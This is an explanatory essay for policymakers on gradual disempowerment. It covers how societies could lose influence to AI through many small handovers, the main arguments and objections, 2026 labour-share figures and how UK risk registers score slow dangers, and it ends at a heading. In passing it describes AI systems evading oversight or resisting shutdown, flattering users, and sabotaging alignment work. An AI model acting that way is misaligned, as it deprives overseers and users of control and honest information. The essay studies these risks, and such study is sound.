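# Bringing the gradual loss of human control to AI to the attention of governments

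## What gradual loss of human control means

Gradual loss of human control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a scenario in which people across whole societies lose influence over economic, cultural and political decisions through many small handovers to AI systems. Researchers usually call it gradual disempowerment. The AI systems don't rebel, and each handover can look sensible to whoever makes it.

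A public office that decides claims for disability benefit could lose control to an AI system so gradually that it would be hard to say at which step it happened. At first, the system drafts the written decision after a clerk has read the file and reached a view. A year later, the system also recommends an outcome, which the clerk accepts or changes. Later still, the system decides, and its decision goes out at the end of the day unless a clerk objects. Throughout, the clerks keep their jobs and have the power to stop a bad decision.

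Even when AI only drafts text, it can influence the people using it. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. When AI makes recommendations, there is also automation bias, the tendency to lean on automated output and discount whatever contradicts it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people working on an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. In the office's last step, every correction takes extra effort because doing nothing now means approval. If each clerk has 300 decisions to review in a six-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each. The experiment indicates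 the direction of the effect in such an office but not its size, because annotation differs from applying welfare law and the strength of the bias varies with the task and with how accountable people are.

The question has no single answer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as having levels and as always belonging to someone. The clerks have probably lost control over individual claims by the last step, if not before, but the ministry above them may still have it. People still run the policy if relaxing a rule changes the next month's decisions, and if the ministry's inspectors can pull a file and recognise a mistake. If the ministry has let go everyone who knew the rules well enough to do that, it is losing control too. The claimant may never have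 had much control. Such systems have already caused harm. The paper cites the Netherlands, where AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud.

Software has recently become able to do more of the work alone. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents reliably completed some programming tasks of about half an hour. By December 2026, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were working in large teams as well as alone. An office that wanted to move to the last step would no longer have to wait long for the technology.

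### From one office to a society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the term. It describes how incremental improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the systems society depends on, including the economy, culture and the state, without an abrupt takeover. People steer these systems partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems have so far needed human labour and judgement to run. As AI replaces that labour and judgement, both kinds of influence can weaken.

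The benefits office alone falls far short of this. It becomes part of the scenario when tax authorities, banks, newsrooms and courts also hand over work to AI, until a government that wanted to reverse one handover could not find the staff or outside experts to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and elections still take place, but people have less and less influence over the decisions that shape the future. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs, although the economy around them may be growing. Politicians would need to explain the two very differently, because absolute disempowerment would be an obvious catastrophe, at least by the time it arrived, while a country could be some way into relative disempowerment with rising incomes and contented voters.

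There is less agreement on how permanent the loss must be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and can never regain a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation does not meet this test. Nor does the benefits office, as long as the ministry could hire and train clerks again. The test helps distinguish a catastrophe from an inconvenience, but a government that waited until it was met before acting would have no realistic way to restore human influence.

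### Active and passive loss of control

Governments mostly encounter this subject under the name "loss of control". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or stop it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It then distinguishes two pathways to losing it.

Active loss of control happens when AI systems themselves undermine human oversight, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. They may do this because somebody designed or instructed them to, or because they are misaligned, meaning they tend to act against the intentions of the people who build and use them.

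Passive loss of control happens when people stop exercising real oversight, as in the benefits office. An AI system's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to follow, or people may trust the system and have no duty to check it. Competition also discourages oversight, because a company or government that insists on checking can fall behind one that does not.

Passive loss of control and gradual disempowerment overlap a good deal, but passive loss of control concerns the oversight of particular systems, while gradual disempowerment concerns a society's ability to direct itself. One can occur without the other. An office that approves its software's decisions without checking them has lost oversight, but the society around it may still be able to correct that. Conversely, every firm could watch its AI systems closely and every system could do exactly what its owner wants, yet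 most people would lose much of their bargaining power if owners no longer needed employees and the state no longer needed taxpayers. Chin and colleagues make the same distinction between losing control of AI systems and losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways.

How quickly humans lose control is a separate question from whether the loss is active or passive. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which approaches the subject through safety engineering, lists active versus passive and sudden versus slow as two distinctions, and classes gradual disempowerment under speed. Passive loss could be quick, for example if an army switched to automated targeting in the first week of a war. In practice, writers pair active with sudden and passive with gradual, which blurs the two distinctions.

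The terminology affects what officials read. If they look up "loss of control", they will find much about AI systems that evade oversight and little about people who stop overseeing them. After a few sentences on the passive pathway, the 2025 edition devotes the rest of its section on loss of control to the active one, which it describes as more commonly discussed. Bengio and colleagues confine their 2026 section to active loss of control, and a footnote refers readers interested in the passive kind to a section on human autonomy, which is mainly about individuals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also restates both pathways but reviews only unintentional active loss of control.

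### Three neighbouring dangers

The best-known AI danger is a sudden takeover, in which a misaligned system seizes power. Accounts of it often feature superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a seizure of power. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI that is far less capable than superintelligence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales asks when AI gaining power would mean people losing it. Chin and colleagues summarise three mechanisms from that work. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they need or want; and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Domination is the kind of takeover shown in films. Incapacitation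 is close to absolute disempowerment and disenfranchisement is close to relative disempowerment, and neither obviously requires a hostile AI.

Policymakers already know about job loss, so a briefing on gradual disempowerment can easily turn into a conversation about unemployment. Someone who loses a job but keeps a vote, an adequate income and a government that needs public consent has been seriously harmed, but still has a say in how the country is run. Job loss matters to gradual disempowerment because work also gives people leverage. In October 2026, Kulveit told CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight in the military, and compared states run largely by AI to oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they depend little on most of their citizens. People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. The clerks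 in the benefits office have become what CBS News calls "approvers", and no labour statistic would show this change.

Of the related concepts, the hardest to distinguish from gradual disempowerment is a small group of people using AI to seize power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, requires three things for the extreme form: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group severely disempowers a majority of people, and its position becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. Such a seizure of power has winners and is usually planned, whereas gradual disempowerment requires neither winners nor a plan. In its full form, even the people at the top lose control.

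Whether the full form is credible is disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that it is hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems reliably served their intentions. These people would have truthful advisers to warn them, and few enough rivals to strike a deal with. The reply's rough guess is that disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The notes are rough, as they acknowledge, but the objection is a good one. The reply also concedes an intermediate case, in which owners and officials let competition run and everyone else loses influence, although nobody set out to take power. For an ordinary voter this would amount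 to gradual disempowerment, but for the remaining elite it would not, since somebody could still reverse it.

### Two hard cases

A minister might always follow an AI system's advice, and the advice might be good. Kulveit and colleagues foresee politicians who appear to make decisions but rely on AI to tell them what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the law is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that this seems fine if the AI is well aligned. It argues that people are often selfish or incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to something better could itself be a grave mistake.

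Deference to AI is, on its own, weak evidence that people are losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that they could disempower the user. They count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. Deferring to someone does not in itself meet this definition, and neither does losing a skill, as when a navigator who uses satellite positioning forgets how to navigate by the stars. A well-informed minister who follows AI advice that serves her own aims would therefore not count as disempowered. But the definition applies to individuals, and Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent, structural and pervasive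 form.

Whether a government is still in control depends more on what would happen if the AI's advice turned bad than on how often ministers follow it. A minister who checks the advice and agrees every time has the same record as one who is no longer able to check. The difference shows only when the minister wants something else, because the department then needs people who can work out an alternative, and the minister's refusal has to take effect. Control also depends on who drew up the options. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, warns of agenda control, which is power over which options reach the people who choose. The minister never learns of the options an AI system leaves out. A minister who sets the goals and could depart from the advice is still in charge, however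 rarely they do so. If nobody in a cabinet could depart from it, the cabinet has undergone relative disempowerment, even if it is governing well.

A rich population could live on dividends from automated firms, with everyone comfortable and nobody working. The reply to Kulveit and colleagues treats this as a reason not to worry about the economy, because if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The reply concedes that the owners would be a small fraction of humanity, so the hard case has to assume that everybody holds shares.

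Even then, a dividend provides income without giving people a say in decisions. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company whose share price collapses when its board tries to overrule its AI systems, because the systems had the better strategy. Shareholders of such a firm own it but cannot steer it without losing money. Their dividends also depend on the courts and the state continuing to honour their claim after the state no longer needs their work. If they can still change the tax law and redirect the firms, they are rich and free. But if they receive the money without having any such influence, they have undergone relative disempowerment and would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped.

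Some people would accept losing control to AI. 80,000 Hours says some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. It sees the danger as handing over control unintentionally and in ways few people would endorse. Whether a loss of control is acceptable is a judgement about values, which a definition can't settle.

### Five stages of government attention

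Getting a government to notice the gradual loss of human control happens in stages. It helps to distinguish five of them, because a campaign can reach one and stall there for years. The examples all come from the debate on loss of control of AI.

1. Awareness means that legislators or officials know of the problem. The House of Lords Library explained both the active and the passive pathway to peers in a briefing for a debate in January 2026.
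2. Public recognition means that someone in authority acknowledges it openly. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, spoke of autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight and control.
3. A place on the agenda means that an institution sets aside time for it. The House of Lords scheduled a short debate on safe and controllable AI for 8 January 2026.
4. Staff and money mean that people work on it for a living. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, has one team on control and another on alignment.
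5. Binding action means that somebody must now behave differently. California's Senate Bill 53, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes it, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, report and respond to.

Only the first of these examples explicitly deals with the passive pathway, and the briefing covers it in a single paragraph. McCallum's warning was about systems that evade control, and the institute's control team works on preventing AI from undermining control. The Californian law relies on incidents, but a slow handover like the one in the benefits office may never produce one.

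## The argument that people could lose influence without an AI takeover

A gradual loss of human influence to AI may never produce an incident, so the case for worrying about it has to rest partly on argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make that argument most fully in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of their paper that appeared at a machine-learning conference in July 2025.

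### Six premises

In simplified form, the argument runs as follows.

1. The economy, the state and culture serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. This can be true even if they serve many people badly. It only requires that things would be clearly worse if these systems ignored what people want.
2. Two things keep them serving people: deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. The dependence has to matter a good deal. If ballots and purchases were enough by themselves, losing it would change little.
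3. If the systems come to need human labour and thought less, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. A lot has to be true here. AI must be able to replace people in most roles, organisations must actually use it that way, and votes and property rights must lose some of their force once nobody depends on the people who hold them.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those results more effectively. This assumes that human scruples or inefficiency now hold some harm back. A debt collector may go easy on a widow, for instance, where software that maximises repayments would not.
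5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. As it stands this is hard to deny, since money buys political influence. The argument also needs the harmful effects to outrun the corrective ones.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps for good. For that to happen, nobody must stop the process while it is still possible to stop it.

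Evidence for an early premise does not support the later ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar sequence, in which people hand over authority, their agency erodes, and they lose any realistic way to restore it, and says that each step needs its own argument. A survey showing that offices delegate more to AI would support the first step but not the last.

The six premises also omit the forecast that AI will become good enough to replace people in most roles. Anyone who rejects that forecast can accept all six premises and still not worry.

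The premises also don't require AI systems to disobey anyone or cooperate with one another. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind but finds no real case in it that AIs would collude against humans. He points out that Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to collude much with each other. He is probably right about that, but fiercely competing companies could bring about the same result without coordinating, and the competition would put any company that held back at a disadvantage.

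Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. Premise 1 requires only that they had some control. Nobody has ever steered a whole economy, but a ruler who starved the farmers or failed to pay the soldiers soon had a weaker state.

### Why companies need people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending. These figures overlap because the first measures GDP as income and the second measures it as expenditure. Together they explain why companies that care only about profit still do a good deal for people. A company needs staff, so it has to offer wages and conditions they will accept. It also needs customers, most of whom work for other employers.

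Suppose a haulage company automates the work of its dispatchers and later its drivers. Its costs fall, and rivals have to follow or lose contracts. Each company has acted sensibly, and no company's layoffs noticeably reduce its own sales. Once most employers have done the same, wages make up a small part of national income. How much a household can buy then depends on what it owns and what the state gives it. The drivers can also no longer stop the lorries by striking, which was their main way of getting their demands heard.

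Companies could reach this point without running out of customers, because other companies and the state could replace household spending. The haulage company might earn most of its money carrying equipment to data centres for other automated companies, or supplies for the army. Total output could keep rising while a shrinking share of it went to households. The economy could therefore grow even under absolute disempowerment, in which people can't secure basic needs.

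If AI can do most of workers' jobs, they would quite likely lose bargaining power. That alone doesn't show that people as a whole would become poor, because the profits still go to somebody, and the outcome depends on who receives them.

### Why governments need people

A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and people to carry out its decisions. If most of its revenue came from AI capital, it would have less reason to look after its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore proposes that governments tax the use of AI early, while they still have a reason to.

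The link between paying tax and having political influence is weaker than this suggests. Pensioners in most democracies pay less to the state than they receive, yet governments still seek their votes. However, pensioners also benefit from the votes of workers, who have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves. No democracy has had an electorate made up almost entirely of people who receive more than they pay.

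Officials are a less obvious check on a leader's power. An order to ignore an election result has to pass through thousands of people, including clerks, police officers and soldiers. Some will leak it and others will refuse to carry it out, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. Automating these officials' work would remove many of the chances to refuse. Designers could program the software to reject some orders, but whoever controls the software would decide which ones.

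Unlike the loss of tax revenue, this could happen well before AI replaces most workers, because a state would only have to automate the relatively few jobs it relies on to enforce its will.

### Culture, and why the three may not correct one another

Culture includes the beliefs, stories and habits that people pass on. Historically, groups whose beliefs left them unable to work or feed themselves tended to decline, so culture stayed roughly compatible with human survival. If machines did the producing, that constraint would no longer apply. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which disputes most of the argument, accepts this point and says it makes cultural change more frightening.

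*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture matters most, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It describes a cycle in which a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then bad regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. As evidence, it says that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how large those effects are, so the example is better evidence that AI could distort culture this way than of how much it has.

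*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that AI may produce most culture, but people will still pay for it and so decide what succeeds. It adds that people harmed by manipulative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. That seems reasonable for compulsive scrolling, but less convincing for beliefs that almost everyone comes to share, because there would be nobody obviously better off to copy. Culture also shapes what people want to pay for, so their spending is not a fully independent check on it.

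Each of the three systems could in principle repair the others. If workers lose bargaining power, the state can redistribute income. If the state stops responding to citizens, voters and the press can put pressure on it. If the press deteriorates, regulators or new competitors can step in. Kulveit calls this reasoning a shell game, because each answer is reasonable but passes the problem to another institution that would also depend less on people. If a parliament wanted to tax automated companies, for example, the companies would use their profits to lobby against it. Voters could no longer threaten to strike, and they would get much of their information from AI.

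But three systems that start out serving people might also keep each other doing so. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a version of this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would limit it.

The best defence of this argument is that a single cause weakens all three safeguards at once. Independent safeguards seldom fail together, but these would no longer be independent, which is a good reason to trust them less. Showing that they would actually fail requires knowing how fast each one weakens and how quickly the others respond, and nobody has worked that out.

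### Would people still own the capital and hold the vote?

Somebody would still own the AI systems that do the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even AI systems with wages of their own might earn very little, since anyone can cheaply run more of them, which lowers the wages. Human income from capital would then be far larger than AI income. Cowen expects ownership to be widely spread, given how cheaply people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, adds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could tax the income from capital and direct the money mainly to people who lost their jobs. Such a tax might distort the economy less than taxes on people do, because AI systems may have no notion of leisure and so no reason to work less.

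These are serious points, and there are three main replies to them.

Property is only worth something if a state enforces ownership. Today, most people who lose their savings can go back to work, but pensioners who lose their pensions often can't. A population living on dividends would be in the same position as those pensioners, so a single change in the law could do far more damage than it could today.

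Ordinary people may also not own the assets that gain value from AI. In early 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the leading AI companies. This weakens the claim that everyone will share in the gains. It does little to show that humans as a whole would lose out, because the same rules also stop AI systems from buying these shares, and a small number of people would probably become extremely rich.

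The third reply is that formal rights can outlast real power. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It collects money in the monarch's name, as its predecessors have since the Middle Ages, but the monarch long ago lost any say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Shareholders and voters might likewise keep their formal rights but lose their power.

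The history of the monarchy supports the argument less than it seems to, because English kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and James II lost the throne after defying Parliament. People who hold formal power tend to defend it, and today's office-holders would see the danger coming if they had honest AI advisers. Kulveit replies that the AI systems in a ministry or company would serve the institution, as the person nominally in charge often does. A minister might find that the department's systems were pursuing its published targets very competently, and that changing the targets meant opposing the whole department.

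The objection is therefore stronger for heads of government and major shareholders, who could probably retain influence by insisting on it early, than for an ordinary voter with a few shares.

### Could loyal AI delegates represent people?

Everyone might have an AI system that negotiated, invested and followed politics for them. People would then be at no disadvantage in competence, however complicated the economy became. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list such systems among the possible remedies.

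Even an AI delegate that serves its owner perfectly may be unable to change the situation its owner is in. For example, several countries in an arms race might each have a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. All of them would be better off if they all stopped, but each diplomat might correctly advise its own government not to stop first. A government with a weaker diplomat might also reject any complicated deal for fear of being outwitted. However, cleverer negotiators might find an agreement that humans had missed. It is not clear whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more capable together.

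The other difficulty is that most people use whatever they can buy, so their delegates would come from the companies and governments that build the most capable systems. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users rated conversations more favourably than average when the conversations had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. In a separate test, a model trained to judge answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A company that shaped its delegates mainly by customers' ratings could end up selling delegates that flatter them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the AI, though, and ratings given straight after a conversation can't show what people would say a year later.

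*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slightly disloyal AI systems would not last. While people were slowly losing influence, developers could use millions of AI systems to work on making AI more faithful to its users. Systems that were loyal enough would make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. Systems that were too disloyal would sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover.

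This objection is strong against the technical obstacle, but developers also have to want more truthful systems, and customers have to choose them. The same critique describes a scenario in which that could fail. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and people gain an advantage over one another by using systems that spend some resources on worthless aims of their own. People then adopt beliefs that justify the practice and start to prefer AI that doesn't warn them about it. Those who still want the truth can buy it, but they are a shrinking minority. The critique calls this scenario more convincing than expected, though still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

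### New work and slow adoption

Mechanisation destroyed many jobs over two centuries, but people found others. According to this argument, they did so because earlier machines took over particular tasks and none could do the new tasks that appeared. AI would be different if it could learn a new task as quickly as a person and do it for less, because it would then do most of the new tasks too.

The argument is easier to believe if AI replaces only some human work. Some work will stay with people because customers want a person, as with nursing or live music, or because the law requires one. This could keep many people employed, but it would protect their influence much less, since a government can keep working during a strike by musicians. Sharma and colleagues expect that before AI works alone, people will compete with coworkers who use it. They warn that teams of people and AI could win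 on efficiency even if their output reflected human values less well. Employment figures could stay healthy while people lost influence in these ways.

Adoption may also be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations and laws change far more slowly than software. That would give schools, courts and tax systems time to adapt. Jedlička argues that adoption will also be uneven. He thinks the European Union may cope better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of social security and workers' rights, and that the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy lets it decide how AI is used. If so, different outcomes in different countries seem more likely than the global, permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

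If countries adopt AI at different speeds, one that keeps people in charge can serve as an example, and perhaps as a refuge. But if automation makes its rivals richer and better armed, its government will come under pressure to copy them. How much slow adoption protects people therefore depends on how large an advantage automation gives. Speed also varies by task. Software that drafts letters can spread through a ministry in months, while a new welfare system takes years to design.

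*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most of the work on this problem can wait because the problem would develop gradually. People will understand it far better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them with it, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover leaves no time to respond. This is the objection a busy official is most likely to find persuasive. It assumes, contrary to premise 3, that the ability to respond won't weaken in the meantime. Some measures are also much easier to take early. For example, a ministry can keep experienced staff more easily than it can train new ones after the last expert has left.

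### People would notice and stop it

Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides into catastrophe with little meaningful opposition. He argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers in the Swing Riots destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, screenwriters in the United States went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were.

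He expects two camps to form, one of AI companies and everyone whose living depends on them, and the other of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. The conflict between them could slow the spread of AI, reverse it, or send it in a direction nobody has predicted. This is a gap in the argument, because it isn't very plausible that hundreds of millions of people would lose their livelihoods without much happening politically.

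His examples also show that resistance depends on whether the people resisting are still needed. The Luddites noticed exactly what was happening to them and still lost, and Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more bargaining power because studios still needed their scripts. If employers no longer needed workers, a strike would put little pressure on anyone. People could still riot, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-equipped security forces could contain them. That scenario is less like a peaceful drift, because a government that uses such forces against its citizens is deliberately taking power from them.

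When people protest matters more than whether they notice they are losing influence. Protest is most effective while governments and employers still depend on the protesters, but at that stage the harm is smallest and the fewest people are angry. Relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while their incomes rise, gives them even less to be angry about.

### What the 2026 figures show

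Some of the early stages can be measured. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search website, US businesses outside farming produced 1.7% more in the second quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose 0.3%. It lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with general efficiency gains and a better allocation of workers. Hours did not fall, so employers as a whole still wanted about as much human labour as before.

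The share of output that goes to workers has fallen. Indeed Hiring Lab puts it at 65% in the early 1950s. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.9%, which GDN Online describes as the lowest since the series began in 1947. These statistics use a different measure from the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so the difference between 60% and 52.9% is not a fall.

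The share fell by almost a percentage point in nine months, which is fast compared with its fall of 12 points over more than seventy years. But statisticians revise these figures. They first estimated the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, then lowered it to 53.7% by the next quarter's release, a change nearly half as large as the recent drop. GDN Online attributes the long decline to causes such as weaker trade unions and globalisation, and most of it happened before AI could do much office work. The figures are consistent with the first steps of the economic mechanism, but they would look much the same if AI had contributed little.

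None of these series shows who makes the decisions inside a company. The direct evidence on delegation is about individuals. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not determine why. The mix of people sending feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. In some conversations the harm had already happened, as users had sent AI-written personal messages and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own.

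There is evidence that output is growing faster than human work, that workers receive a smaller share of it, and that some people let AI make personal judgements they later wish they had made themselves. The rest of the argument is extrapolation: that AI will replace people in nearly every role, that governments will respond by listening to people less, and that the loss of influence will become impossible to reverse.

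Most of the disagreement is about one part of premise 3, whether votes, shares and public office will keep their force when the people who hold them are no longer needed. Many critics accept that AI will do much of the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that humans will eventually do almost none of it, but still finds the argument unpersuasive. Cowen and *How to Count AIs* predict that votes, shares and public office will largely keep their force, while Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken as the dependence on people that supported them declines. No government has yet been able to do without nearly all of its citizens, so history offers only partial comparisons.

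## Whether the risk is improbable, and how officials weigh uncertain dangers

Officials use the phrase "low-probability, high-impact" for dangers such as a failure of the whole national electricity grid. A minister who has just heard the argument that gradual disempowerment is a risk may well put it in the same category. But the label can mean that the chance is known and small, that nobody knows the chance, or that each step is likely and only the end state is in doubt. A sensible ministry would respond differently to each.

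### What "low probability" can mean

Nobody can know that a risk is small without a record of past cases or a well-tested model. Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down because they have records of many houses over many years. There is no such record of societies that have handed most of their work and judgement to machines.

An unknown chance is not necessarily a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that an official has 90% confidence in experts who put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, and 10% confidence in experts who put it at 20%. The official's overall estimate should be about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the figure from the more trusted experts. Nearly all of that comes from the 20% estimate, which the official thinks is probably wrong.

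Most of the steps in gradual disempowerment are likely, and the early ones are already visible, but it is uncertain whether they would end in a loss of control. In December 2024, 30% of US workers used general-purpose AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, and by the middle of 2025 the figure had reached 46%. UN News (2026) reported that more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week by July 2026. People can also lose skills when they rely on AI. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues describe, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it for diagnosis. None of this shows a society losing control, but it is reasonable to expect more delegation without assuming any exotic event.

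The middle steps are more contestable, especially the claim that votes and property would lose their force. Two officials could agree that every step is more likely than not and still disagree widely about the conclusion, because small differences over each step compound. If an argument has six steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all six happen is 53%. At 70% each, it is 12%.

Each of those percentages has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened, which tends to make the later ones higher. A government is more likely to neglect its taxpayers if AI has already replaced most of them than it is today. A single probability for the end state also leaves out other outcomes that matter. If the process stopped after four steps, people might have lost a good deal of influence and be able to recover it only with great difficulty.

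### How a risk register scores a danger

A risk register is a government's list of dangers, scored by likelihood and impact over a set period. The UK's current one, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of an internal security assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that, for the 2023 edition, an owner, usually a department, assessed each risk's likelihood and impact. Likelihood meant the chance that the scenario would occur at least once in the period, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*.

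The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the current scales for likelihood and impact, which both run from 1 to 5. A likelihood below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and above 25% scores 5. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

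The period for judging likelihood is five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious threats such as cyber attacks, because those change faster. As a result, an attack with a 2.4% chance of happening each year scores lower for likelihood (3) than an accident with a 1.1% chance (4).

### What a longer window does to the score

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an irreversible loss of human control were 1% every year. The chance of avoiding it for *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of it happening within that time would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

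| Window | Chance of at least one irreversible loss | Likelihood score on the UK scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0% | 3 |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 3 |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 4 |
| 30 years | 26.0% | 5 |

Over five years, this danger would rank one band below a pandemic. Over thirty years, it would reach the top band without any change in the danger itself. The pandemic would be in the top band too, because a 5–25% chance over five years becomes roughly 26–82% over thirty if the yearly chance stays constant. A longer window can therefore put two constant dangers in the same band of the register, even though it doesn't change which is more likely.

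The order can change altogether depending on how far ahead people look, because they may expect a danger to grow. In the 2026 global risk ranking by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, harm from AI comes 30th over the short term and fifth over ten years, the largest jump of any risk, according to Atelier Horizons' *wef global risks 2026 digest*. The Forum's category covers every kind of harm from AI, so the ranking doesn't show where gradual disempowerment would place.

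### Why a slow trend has no yearly chance

A constant yearly chance suits a risk like an earthquake, because five years without one leave the country no worse off. In gradual disempowerment, the damage happens during years that seem uneventful, so a constant yearly chance describes it poorly.

Suppose a ministry automates its casework and stops recruiting. Each year 8% of its remaining experienced caseworkers leave, and once fewer than a fifth of the original number remain, there are too few to train replacements. The ministry crosses that line in year 20. A register published in year 14 covers the period to year 19, so it correctly lists the chance of crossing the line as zero. The next year's edition covers the period to year 20, so it lists the chance as 100%, and the likelihood score rises from 1 to 5. By then, 71% of the experienced caseworkers have already left.

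A real ministry would not decline so neatly, and its officials would not know exactly where the line was. That uncertainty makes the jump less abrupt, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. A register scores the chance of an event within the window, but the decisions that matter in that time may be ones that make an event unavoidable later. There may also be no event at all, because a handover that has been going on for a decade doesn't happen "at least once" in the way a flood does.

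### What the UK government does with slow dangers

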